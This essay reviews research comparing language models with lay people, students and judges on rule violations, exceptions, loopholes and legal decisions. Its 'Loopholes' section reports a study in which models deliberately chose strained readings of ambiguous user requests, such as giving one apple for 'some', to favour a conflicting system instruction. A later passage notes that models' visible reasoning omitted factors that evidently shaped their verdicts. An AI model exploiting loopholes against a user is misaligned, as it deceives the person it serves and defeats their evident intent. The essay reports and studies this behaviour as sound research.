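The experiment with the cruel dog owner would be a better test because it changes how much the owner deserves disapproval without changing the rule. The researcher then doesn't have to rely on a model's later rating of the owner's conduct. If GPT-4 called the cruel owner more of a rule-breaker than the kind one, disapproval would have some influence on its verdicts after all. Almeida and colleagues did not include this experiment among their eight.

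### When it is acceptable to break a rule

An ambulance that drives through a park where vehicles are banned breaks the text of the rule. It also goes against the rule's purpose, because it makes an accident more likely. Most people would still want it to go through. Judging whether an exception is acceptable therefore involves considerations outside both the text and the purpose of the rule, such as the patient's life.

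Jin, Levine and colleagues tested whether the language models of that time could predict which exceptions people accept (*When to Make Exceptions*, 2022). They assembled 148 vignettes about three rules, with answers from participants in the United States. The rule against jumping a queue is a social convention, and the rule against interfering with other people's property exists in many cultures. The researchers invented the third rule, which forbids children at a summer camp from cannonballing into the pool (jumping in curled up, with a big splash).

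| Story | People who said it was acceptable |
|---|---|
| A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skips the queue | 5% |
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar orders without queuing | 88% |
| Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows because a stranger offers him $100 | 3% |
| Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter because a stranger will otherwise kill his son | 87% |
| Splashes would ruin the art beside the pool, and a very small child who makes a big splash wants to cannonball | 32% |
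| The noise would distract the art class, and a child must jump in quickly to escape a bee | 70% |

The pool rule tests reasoning about purpose because its purpose changes from story to story. A quiet jump that makes a big splash does a lot of harm if the rule is meant to keep paintings dry, but none if it is meant to prevent noise. Because the rule is new, a model cannot rely on examples of its usual exceptions in the training data.

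The models had to predict the majority's yes-or-no answer. The main model was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained further on human feedback. Jin and colleagues compared its direct answers with those it gave under a procedure they called MoralCoT, in which the model first answers questions about the purpose of the rule, whether the act is compatible with that purpose, and who would gain or lose from an exception. It then receives its own answers and judges whether breaking the rule is acceptable. The steps come from a theory that people judge exceptions by asking what everyone affected could agree to.

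The main score was weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and, unlike plain accuracy, falls sharply if a model rarely gives one of the two answers. The comparison also included Delphi++, which was trained on more than 1.7 million ethical judgments.

| System | Weighted F1 | Accuracy | Errors that wrongly rejected an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 46.0 | 60.8% | 100% |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 53.9 | 64.4% | 98.5% |
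| Delphi++ | 58.3 | 62.2% | 76.8% |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 67.0% |

The procedure raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, or two to three stories out of 148, though Jin and colleagues emphasise the improvement in F1. InstructGPT had been answering "no" to almost everything. With the procedure, it allowed exceptions much more often but wasn't much better at choosing them. Its estimated probabilities differed from the proportion of people who said yes by an average of 38 percentage points, with or without the procedure.

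Nearly all the improvement came from the queuing stories, where F1 rose from 42.4 to 62.1. On the property stories, F1 was 70.7, almost the same as the 70.6 from always answering "no". On the pool rule it rose only from 50.5 to 54.0, although this rule depended most on working out a new purpose.

InstructGPT's answers to the intermediate questions may explain the poor result. When Jin and colleagues tested it on the purpose of the rules, it scored 36.6, below the 41.5 that guessing would give. It did better than guessing on questions about who would be harmed and who would benefit. In 79% of its explanations for its direct answers, it cited the rule and ignored the special circumstances. For example, it would forbid cannonballing to protect the art class even if there was no class that day.

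InstructGPT therefore relied heavily on the rules' text, whereas GPT-4, a year later, gave considerable weight to good purposes in the study with the Irish rules. This difference isn't evidence of progress, because GPT-4 was asked whether someone broke a rule, while InstructGPT was asked whether an exception was acceptable. InstructGPT is also several generations old, so its scores are now only of historical interest.

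### Loopholes

Someone who asks for an exception wants to break a rule's text for a good reason, while someone who uses a loophole follows the text to defeat the rule's purpose. The visitor with muddy feet would be using a loophole if he had read the "no shoes" sign, understood that his host wanted a clean floor, and taken off his shoes in the mud outside because the sign didn't mention feet.

In 2023, Murthy and colleagues examined whether language models could predict how people judge the use of loopholes and what consequences it would have. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) examined whether models use loopholes themselves. In its scenarios, the system instruction gives a model one goal, and a user makes an ambiguous request that conflicts with that goal. The researchers generated many of these scenarios from templates, varying details such as the number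 and value of the items involved.

The study found that when their system instruction conflicted with what the user wanted, models put the instruction first by choosing a convenient reading of the request. In a hypothetical case, a model told to keep as many apples as possible might hand over one apple when a user asks for "some", which fits the word only on a strained reading and is plainly fewer than the user expected. This selective misreading suggests more than poor comprehension, because a model that merely failed to understand the user would make the same mistake when it had nothing to gain.

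This evidence is about what models do, while the experiments on rule violation and exceptions collected judgments about other people's conduct. A model's actions can differ from its judgments. In the kidney stories, models held patients responsible for their illness but still gave them an equal chance of a transplant. Similarly, a model might agree with people that the visitor with muddy feet had abused his host's rule, and then hand over a single apple.

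## Rule judgments on new stories, reworded instructions and different thinking times

The four models that judged the power plant and the king's speed limit may have seen those stories in training, because they were already on the open web. A model that had also learned people's answers could repeat them without working out whether anybody broke a rule. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules*, describe five experiments meant to distinguish memorised answers from a general grasp of rules. They posted a first version in March 2025 and a longer one in August 2026, by which time they had tested 13 models. They conclude that at least some models have conceptual competence with rules, which means applying the concept correctly to new cases, responding to differences that matter and ignoring those that don't.

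### Stories written after the training data ended

For the first experiment, the researchers wrote new versions of the stories about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. The models' training data ended between August 2023 and May 2024, before the new versions existed. These are the two versions of the restaurant story.

| | Original story | New story |
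|---|---|---|
| Rule | A restaurant owner posts a rule: "No Dogs Permitted" | The management posts a notice: "Dogs are forbidden" |
| Purpose | To prevent interruptions by unruly pets | To stop noisy pets disturbing customers |
| Breaks text and defeats purpose | Joe brings his unruly dog | Vicky brings her noisy dog |
| Breaks only the text | Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
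| Defeats only the purpose | Bill brings a naughty monkey | Paula brings a squawking parrot |
| Neither | Steve has a dinner meeting with colleagues | Josh takes his friend Lara to lunch |

The experiment compared 115 people with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2. Each person and each run of a model judged either all 16 old cases or all 16 new ones. Because of a mistake, each model had 240 runs, twice as many as planned. The researchers discarded 62 of GPT-4o's runs because they failed an attention check or contained numbers outside the scale.

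A rule's text and purpose both affected the judgments of people and of all four models. Breaking a rule's text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories but only 2.78 in the new ones, contrary to Nunes and colleagues' prediction that people would treat the old and new stories alike.

| Effect on the violation rating | Old stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the text, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
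| Breaking the text, four models | 3.36 to 4.2 | 2.63 to 3.55 |
| Defeating the purpose, four models | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.42 to 3.2 |

The rule's text also had less effect on every model's judgments in the new stories. The rule's purpose had more effect on the models' judgments, an increase that the reported results don't show for people.

On the old stories, all four models gave the rule's text more weight than people did, while on the new ones the human figure falls within the models' range. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply looking up stored answers, since lookup should have made them match people better on the old stories.

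Nunes and colleagues argue that the models must have an implicit grasp of the concept, because they shared the drop in the weight of the text, a difference the experimenters themselves had missed. I would be slower to accept this if the human result turned out to be chance, which is possible because nobody predicted it and the p-value was 0.036. The four models also don't provide independent confirmation, since they learned from overlapping text. If the difference is real, its cause is unknown. In the old restaurant story the owner posts a "rule", while in the new one the management posts a "notice", which may sound less binding, but this is a guess about one of the four stories.

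The new stories also closely resemble the old ones. A model that has read how people judge a case about a guide dog needs to generalize only slightly to judge one about a service dog. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that the model retrieved stored text, but the model could still have learned how people tend to respond to stories of this type.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed the meaning while keeping most of the words. In one, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". On a scale where negative numbers mean immoral, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. When a man closed a lift door on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, people's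 rating rose by more than three points and the model's by 0.19. The model did better on other items. For example, its rating rose about as much as people's when someone "took" a wounded fighter's hand instead of breaking it.

These results show that a model can agree with people on familiar wording and still miss a change that any reader would notice, although GPT-4o-mini is a small model and the stories are not about rules. This problem seems especially likely with questions on law and ethics. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), changing the surface wording of benchmark questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points in both law and ethics, compared with 2.1 points in history.

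### Trying to match the spread of human answers

Almeida and colleagues had chosen each model's temperature after a few trials. Nunes and colleagues instead calculated the standard deviation of people's answers to each of the 32 cases, old and new. They then ran each model ten times at a series of temperatures, starting from zero, and chose the temperature at which its standard deviations were closest to the human ones. This was 0.4 for Claude 3, 0.9 for Gemini, 1.0 for Llama and 1.8 for GPT-4o.

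The models' answers varied less than people's. The standard deviation for a single case averaged 0.32 for people and between 0.05 and 0.21 for the models, and in some cases a model gave the same answer in every run.

This follows from how temperature works. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The temperature setting raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives one answer 99% and another 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the second to about 9%. But if the second answer starts at one in a million, it rises only to about one in a thousand, so a hundred runs will probably all agree.

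Qwen behaved much like this in *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), a study of word associations. At a temperature of 2 it gave an average of 2.6 different first responses to a word, compared with 38.4 from a sample of 100 people. Two other models came much closer to the human figure, with 27.5 and 33.8.

Higher temperatures also have drawbacks. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that they pull average ratings towards the middle of the scale, because answers concentrated on the top rating can only spread downwards. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), text produced at a temperature of 2 was often too garbled to classify. GPT-4o's setting of 1.8 may therefore have contributed to its many discarded runs.

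*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that raising the temperature brought the spread of models' answers closer to people's in an experiment on business decisions. But even a matching spread would not mean the same thing for models as for people, because differences between runs of one model are noise around a single fixed judgment, according to *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026).

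### Other instructions and a reversed scale

A model's answers might also depend on details that should make no difference, such as the wording of the instructions. The second experiment tested this with four newer models (Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3). The researchers used four different system instructions and also reversed the scale, swapping the numbers for agreement and disagreement. Reversing the scale would show whether a model merely tends to choose high numbers or associates a particular number with rule-breaking.

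The effects of text and purpose remained after these changes, and the text again mattered less in the new stories. Across the combinations, the lowest correlation with people's answers was 0.775 and the median was about 0.91.

The new stories were already online by the time of this experiment, so it is a weaker test of memorisation than the first one. The problem mainly affects Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen 3, whose training data runs to the middle of 2025, after the first version of the paper appeared. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash have listed cut-offs before that version, in May 2024 and January 2025.

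This stability is not typical of legal questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language and found that their judgments changed with the form of the question. Some models gave the same judgment to almost everything. The difference may come partly from the task, since the rule stories state the rule's purpose and include many easy cases. It may also come from the measure, since the average effect of text can stay the same while individual verdicts change.

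### People with four seconds to decide

The remaining experiments concern thinking time. They build on a finding about people from the same set of studies that tested rules with good and bad purposes. Flanagan and colleagues gave 359 participants short stories about rules with decent purposes and asked whether the person in each story had violated the rule. Some participants had to answer within four seconds, while the others had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

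Thinking time made almost no difference when text and purpose agreed. When only the text was broken, people judged it a violation in 52% of the hurried answers and 67% of the delayed ones. When only the purpose was defeated, the figures were 43% and 26%. People who had longer to think sided with the text more often, as they also did in a later experiment with 1,204 participants.

Flanagan and colleagues suggest that people first have a moral reaction to the case, and that reflection allows them to override it. But the delayed group also saw the story again next to the question and had to write a short explanation of their answer. Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that having to give reasons may itself have drawn their attention to the words of the rule.

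The two papers also describe the result differently. According to the later paper, delay increased the weight of the text and reduced the weight of the purpose. The original analysis, which the researchers had specified in advance, found a significant change only in the weight of the text. The papers seem to differ because the later one compares percentages and the original compared odds. In percentage points, the average effect of defeating the purpose fell from 39 to 24.

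### Telling a model that it has four seconds

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, carrying out the same fixed series of calculations for each token. An ordinary model can therefore compute more only by writing more. In this experiment every valid answer was a single token, the number on the scale, so a model told to answer within four seconds did as much computing as one told to reflect for 15. The reminder could still affect the answer, but only as text in the prompt.

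Nunes and colleagues had the models answer with a single token and left out the written explanation that people had given. If the models had been free to write out their reasoning, a mention of time could have changed how much they computed. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that urgent wording led nearly all the models it tested to write less, by an average of 10.6% on one set of easy questions.

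The reminder affected the answers of every model except GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. The table shows how often each model judged that the person broke the rule.

| | Only text broken, 4 seconds | Only text broken, 15 seconds | Only purpose defeated, 4 seconds | Only purpose defeated, 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 67% | 43% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 70% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89% | 98% | 18% | 24% |

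Gemini's figures are very close to people's for cases that broke only the rule's text, but it showed no significant change for cases that defeated only the rule's purpose. A reminder to reflect made Claude more likely to see a violation in both kinds of case. People shifted the same way on the text-only cases but the opposite way on the purpose-only cases.

The researchers also acknowledge that they swapped groups by mistake when allocating the runs. If some groups' stories were more clear-cut than others', that could explain part of any difference between the two conditions. This matters most for small differences, such as Claude's six points.

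They repeated the experiment with the four newer models, again with several system instructions and a reversed scale, and collected about 10,000 answers from each. This time the reminder affected every model's answers. It changed those of Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash in the same way that real time pressure had changed people's, and those of GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 in other ways. These changes depended much more on the instructions and the scale than the effects of text and purpose did.

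Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that the two models that reproduced the human pattern may have memorised it. The human experiment was published in 2023, so a model could have learned that hurried people care less about the letter of a rule. They suggest that smaller models may be more prone to this, and recommend comparing different sizes of the same model. The newer models here also have different training data, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Qwen 3 also isn't obviously small. The version they used has 235 billion parameters, although only some are active for any one token, while the Llama model that was unaffected by the reminder has 90 billion.

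The correlations with people were lower in this experiment, with a median of 0.776 and a minimum of 0.56. Even the median is weak evidence that models consider a rule's purpose. Suppose a participant ignored purpose and said "yes" whenever the text was broken and "no" otherwise. Their answers across the four kinds of case would correlate at 0.78 with those of the hurried people and at 0.93 with those of the people who waited. Better evidence is that defeating the purpose changed the models' answers when the text stayed the same.

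### More room to reason

An experimenter can change how much computing a reasoning model does. The last experiment used five such models that were available in early July 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers removed every mention of time from the stories and ran each model 60 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

Text and purpose affected all five models. Effort level made no significant difference for three of them. GPT-OSS reported more violations at low effort than at medium or high, and the size of this effect depended on the kind of case. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of breaking the rule's text shrank as effort rose, from 0.79 at low effort to 0.76 and then 0.69. People, by contrast, had relied more on the text when they had longer to think, and the first version of the paper had suggested that reasoning models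 might do the same.

Nunes and colleagues take the general stability of the judgments as a sign of fluency. They argue that someone who has mastered the concept of a rule can see whether a guest broke it without a chain of inferences. Fluency would explain the result, but so would memorisation, since recalling a stored answer doesn't require deliberation either.

It is also unclear how much extra reasoning took place. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced visible reasoning for only three of its 24 answers at high effort, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for most questions. A higher setting may change very little if a model adjusts its own amount of reasoning and uses little on a question about shoes. The visible reasoning tended to focus on the rule's text, even when only the rule's purpose was defeated, and it seldom mentioned purpose. Yet purpose clearly affected the answers, so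 the written reasoning seems to leave out part of what determines the verdict.

### Could the models have failed?

The researchers treat agreement with people as a sign of competence in the experiment with new stories, but treat a reaction unlike people's as a sign of competence in the experiment with time limits. The first version of the paper left open how a competent model should react to time limits and said that either reaction would point to considerable conceptual capacity. On that interpretation, the time-limit experiment could hardly have produced evidence against competence.

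According to the revised version, a competent model responds to relevant differences but not to irrelevant ones, a principle that can reconcile the two judgments. Whether the dog was noisy is relevant to whether its owner broke the rule, but how long the judge had to think is not. People's answers are a guide to what is relevant only when people judge under good conditions, so a model that copies the effect of haste is copying a human limitation.

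This is a reasonable position, though it assumes that hurried people judge rules less well. Fuller might have disagreed, because people under time pressure gave more weight to a rule's purpose, which on his view brings them closer to what the rule requires. Anyone who treats the slower, more literal answers as the competent ones has already sided with text in the dispute between text and purpose.

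The principle also creates a difficulty for the first experiment. The researchers designed the old and new stories to be equivalent and expected people to treat them alike. If the stories differ only in irrelevant details, a competent model should have given the rule's text the same weight in both. The models' shift counts in their favour only if the stories differ in some way that matters to the rule, and nobody has identified such a difference. Matching people on an unexplained difference shows that a model predicts people's judgments well, but not that it applies the concept correctly.

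Claude 3's reaction to the reminder raises a similar problem. When only the purpose was defeated, the reminder shifted Claude's judgments in the opposite direction to people's. Nunes and colleagues fairly treat this as evidence against memorisation, but by their own principle Claude's judgments should not have shifted at all, so the result can also count against its competence.

The paper's strongest findings are that a rule's purpose still affected the models' judgments when the stories were new, and that the effects persisted when the scale was reversed. Either result could have gone clearly against the models. These findings support the fairly modest claim that the models tested take both the text and the purpose of a rule into account, and not only in the exact stories they may have read.

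A sharper test would keep the familiar wording but change the rule's purpose. Suppose the restaurant bans dogs because a regular customer has a dangerous allergy to them. Derek's guide dog is as well trained as before, but bringing it in now defeats the rule's purpose as well as breaking its text. A model that uses the purpose should become much more likely to answer that Derek broke the rule, while one that relies on the old story would still answer that he didn't.

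## Models, judges and lay people on the same legal questions

Researchers compared models with ordinary people and students on the stories about dogs and shoes. In a court case, models could also be compared with judges. Judges do not always decide as law students or the public would, so a model that disagrees with one of these groups may agree with another.

### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that US federal judges and law students had decided in earlier experiments. The case came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court that tried people for crimes committed in the wars of the 1990s. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had turned the case into an experiment by giving judges 55 minutes to read a file and decide the appeal.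 The fictitious briefs focused on one easily understood issue of law.

The file varied in two ways. A precedent, an earlier decision on the same issue, either supported the lower court's ruling or went against it. The defendant was either Borislav Vuković or Ante Horvat, and legally irrelevant facts about the two men made one of them more sympathetic. Each participant saw one of the four combinations.

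| Who decided the appeal | Did the precedent affect the decision? | Did sympathy for the defendant? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 US federal judges | No detectable effect | Yes |
| 91 students at elite US law schools | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No |

GPT-4o matched the students, not the judges, on both factors. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would influence judges more than the defendant's characteristics would, so GPT-4o also behaved much as the professors expected judges to.

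*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that students and judges differed in their decisions, in how they consulted the documents, and in the kinds of reasons they wrote. It concludes that students cannot stand in for judges in research on legal reasoning. The same objection applies to a model that decides as students do.

In the first version of their paper, Posner and Saran wrote that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges. This is debatable because the precedent was weak. Judges can give a weak precedent little weight without disobeying the law, and GPT-4o may have deferred to this one too much. The 31 judges were not unusual, either. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent, although one of the three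 precedents strongly favoured the defendant.

The sympathy result is harder to defend, because federal judges swear to do justice "without respect to persons" and the defendant's background had no bearing on the legal issue.

### Whether the students were worse judges

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals. They argue that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so it is worse than the professionals unless students are better judges. Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, quote this argument in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025).

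The judges' greater experience doesn't by itself show that their decision is better. Experienced judges are presumably better than students at most of the job, but not necessarily at every part of it. Students could be good at ignoring a defendant's life story because they have just been taught to.

Posner and Saran also argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, since people can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. That is a good reason to want some flexibility in a judge, but the experiment varied how likeable the defendant was, not how bad the result of following the law would be. A judge could respond to likeability without correcting any injustice in the law.

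Norton's account of her own judging is more formalist than the experiment would suggest. A formalist judge applies the law to the facts without regard to sympathy or other outside considerations. When Rapoport asked about decisions that might create a bad precedent, Norton replied that she would make such a decision, even if she disliked it, if the law and the evidence compelled it. She might then add a footnote saying so, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers early that they may get a ruling they will regret, and suggests that they settle. Judges may exercise much of their discretion in this way, outside the decision itself, and an experiment that ends with a decision on paper would not measure it.

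### Asking GPT-4o to judge like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to bring GPT-4o's decisions closer to the judges'. Asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule didn't work, and neither did explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

These details come from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted from the paper and Posner and Saran lightly edited. Claude suggested in the draft that the formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture". Claude also recommended AI for cases in which emotion might cloud human judgment, but Posner and Saran added a note doubting that many such cases exist.

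A larger study suggests that the claim about architecture is wrong. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six vignette experiments where a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular case. Lay people and legal professionals, including judges, answered the same vignettes, and the whole study covered about 50,000 decisions.

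The models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir instructed them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide on the basis of justice. People weighed law against justice under both instructions. GPT-4o can therefore set the law aside when instructed to, but it has more trouble giving some weight to both law and justice, which most people do.

Katz and Zamir also used two prompts like those that had failed in *Judge AI*, asking the models to consider sympathy for a litigant or to predict what judges would decide. These prompts made the models somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people.

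Supplying precedents had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's study, which is more puzzling because a precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal. Perhaps the legal rule in their vignettes already settled the case for the models, so a precedent added nothing. In the appeal, the precedent was one of the few legal reasons for deciding either way.

### Rules, standards and a car accident

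The legal distinction between a rule and a standard helps explain Posner and Saran's second comparison. A rule, such as "do not exceed 30 km/h", settles in advance what somebody must do, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves part of the judgment to whoever applies it. Rules are more predictable, but standards can adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw.

US states use both rules and standards to decide whose law governs an accident connected with more than one state. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.

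In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide such a case. Each judge imagined sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the people involved lived in the other state. One state's law therefore applied under the Wyoming rule, and the other's applied under an ordinary reading of the South Dakota standard. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

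They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. The judges in the war crimes experiment had responded to sympathy. Because these results differ, we can't simply say that judges follow their sympathies while models follow the law.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran then gave the accident case to newer models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges had reached it 52% of the time. The scores of weaker models varied widely.

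The judges' score of 52% could come from guessing or from consistent habits. Tossing a coin between Kansas and Nebraska would be right half the time. A judge who always applied the law of the accident's location would score about the same, because they would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. So would a judge who always chose the law that gave the injured person more money, who would be right in about half the cases in each state.

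Spamann and Klerman report, with some surprise, that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to use the law of the accident's location instead. In a 2021 version of the study, they note that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages.

Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but they warn that not every departure is lawless. A standard gives judges discretion, so a judge may lawfully reach a different result than a surface reading suggests. For instance, a South Dakota judge could think that the place of the accident was the most significant connection.

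This defence is weaker for the Wyoming cases, where the rule left judges no such discretion. If discretion explained most of the departures from the law, judges should have followed the law much more often under the rule than under the standard. They followed it more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. But with only 61 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

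The models' perfect score also means less in South Dakota than in Wyoming. If a standard leaves room for reasonable disagreement, a model that gives the same answer every time is applying one reading of it, which happened to be the one the experimenters scored as correct. Klerman and Spamann's published study could also have been in GPT-5's training data. Federal judges normally have law clerks to research such technical questions, but the judges in the experiment worked without that help.

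Even so, the models did much better than the judges at the task as the experimenters defined it. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the judges occasionally made factual or legal mistakes, which no theory of discretion would excuse. Posner and Saran leave open whether perfect compliance makes a model a better judge.

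### Predicting a real court

Researchers can also ask a model to predict what a court decided, and then check the prediction against the published judgment. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, a Max Planck discussion paper, did this with cases on freedom of assembly from the European Court of Human Rights. They had in mind a judge who uses a model as a clerk, and wanted to know whether legal doctrine would keep such a clerk in line. (Doctrine is the body of principles and tests that a court has developed for deciding a type of case.)

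In the simplest of six treatments, the model received only a description of the case. In the second, it also received an outline of the court's four steps: whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified and what follows. In the other four, a program looked up relevant material and added it to the prompt: passages from the court's guide, a map of how the court's legal concepts and precedents fit together, or both.

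The strongest models did well even without the lookup. Adding the material brought their predictions and reasons significantly closer to the court's. The main analysis used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data ended before the court decided the 13 test cases. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, might have been trained on the judgments. Another limitation is that a language model graded how well the predicted reasons matched the court's.

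Here, more attention to law brought models closer to judges, while in *Judge AI* it separated GPT-4o from them. The European Court's judgments are public, and its judges must justify them in terms of doctrine, so a model that knows the doctrine has a good guide to what they will write. The judges in *Judge AI* decided alone in a laboratory, in under an hour, in a case with no consequences. Their personal reactions may have influenced them more than they would in a real court. It is also possible that such reactions influence real judgments and the published reasons conceal them.

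Using an average human judgment as the benchmark can also mislead. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence given by a group of judges. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, which the paper interprets as a sign that models may sentence more accurately. But suppose three judges give sentences of two, four and six years. Their sentences differ from the mean of four years by an average of 1.3 years. A model that always answers "five years" is one year from the mean, so it does better than the judges on this measure whether or not five years is a good sentence.

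### Victims, doctors and prestigious employers

Liu (2026) found in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* that models do not generally ignore irrelevant personal facts, although such facts about the war crimes defendant did not affect GPT-4o's decisions. Liu tested two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on stories adapted from earlier research.

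The first stories concerned the virtuous-victim effect, the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has harmed them. In one, Ariana borrows her classmate Lucia's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, but people in the earlier research rated a victim's character about 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale. The five models rated it 0.5 to 1.9 points higher.

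In people, this effect nearly disappears when a woman who is sexually assaulted had first agreed to intimacy and then wanted to stop. Liu reports that none of the models penalised such a victim, but the evidence is thin. Only the two versions of ChatGPT rated both kinds of victim, and both gave each victim 9.0, the top of the scale, so a difference could hardly have shown up in the ratings.

Liu also tested halo effects, in which a favourable trait such as prestige affects judgments about something else. In a discrimination case, the models ordered a prestigious employer to pay about 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one. The human ratio was also three, but it came from an analysis of other cases, so the comparison is rough. DeepSeek gave a doctor who had stolen from patients about a year more in prison than a receptionist who had done the same. The other three models that answered showed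 differences of less than four months, and not all in the same direction. People had given the high-status defendant about eight months more.

These figures are imprecise because each model gave only ten valid answers per version of a story, but several models clearly responded to who the parties were. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* likewise found that models judged guilt more consistently than people but still showed biases. For example, they judged guilt more likely when the accuser had reported the crime sooner, which made little difference to people.

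In the war crimes appeal and the car accident, the legal materials pointed to an answer, and the models gave that answer. No law determines how trustworthy Lucia is, and the law seldom sets an exact amount of compensation. The models may therefore be formalist when the law provides an answer, but as easily influenced by irrelevant impressions as people are when it doesn't.

### What the public calls a vehicle

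Some legal questions depend on how ordinary people use a word. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, consulted a model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises this practice but reports that some lawyers and scholars think models are already good enough for judges to consider using.

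An early test used Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Engel and the law professor Richard McAdams asked GPT-3.5 whether objects such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard were vehicles, and compared its answers with those from a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers. They ran each prompt 100 times and chose GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 because they wanted a spread of answers to compare with the public's, not a single best answer.

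GPT-3.5 came reasonably close to the survey results only with some prompts, the most successful of which asked for an answer on a graded scale. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that newer models' legal interpretations often differed from people's too.

Lawyers also read rules differently from the public. In *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), Hannikainen and colleagues asked people in 15 countries whether someone had broken a rule. Most relied more on the rule's text than on its purpose. Legal experts relied on the text even more, because they were better at disregarding their moral view of the act. In another experiment, players also became more literal when they had to match a partner's answer without communicating. Both players can see the words of a rule, but each would have to guess the other's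 moral views.

Legal experience also seems to reduce the influence of politics. *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* compared 253 judges with 800 members of the public. Both groups were culturally divided over issues such as climate change and marijuana, but only the public's interpretations of statutes followed those divisions. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, report that in most experiments lay people behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks.

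Judges can therefore be stricter than the public about a rule's wording and less strict than students about a weak precedent. A model that has learned to be generally "legalistic" would match the judges on wording but not on weak precedents.

### Why models resemble the public over shoes but not judges over appeals

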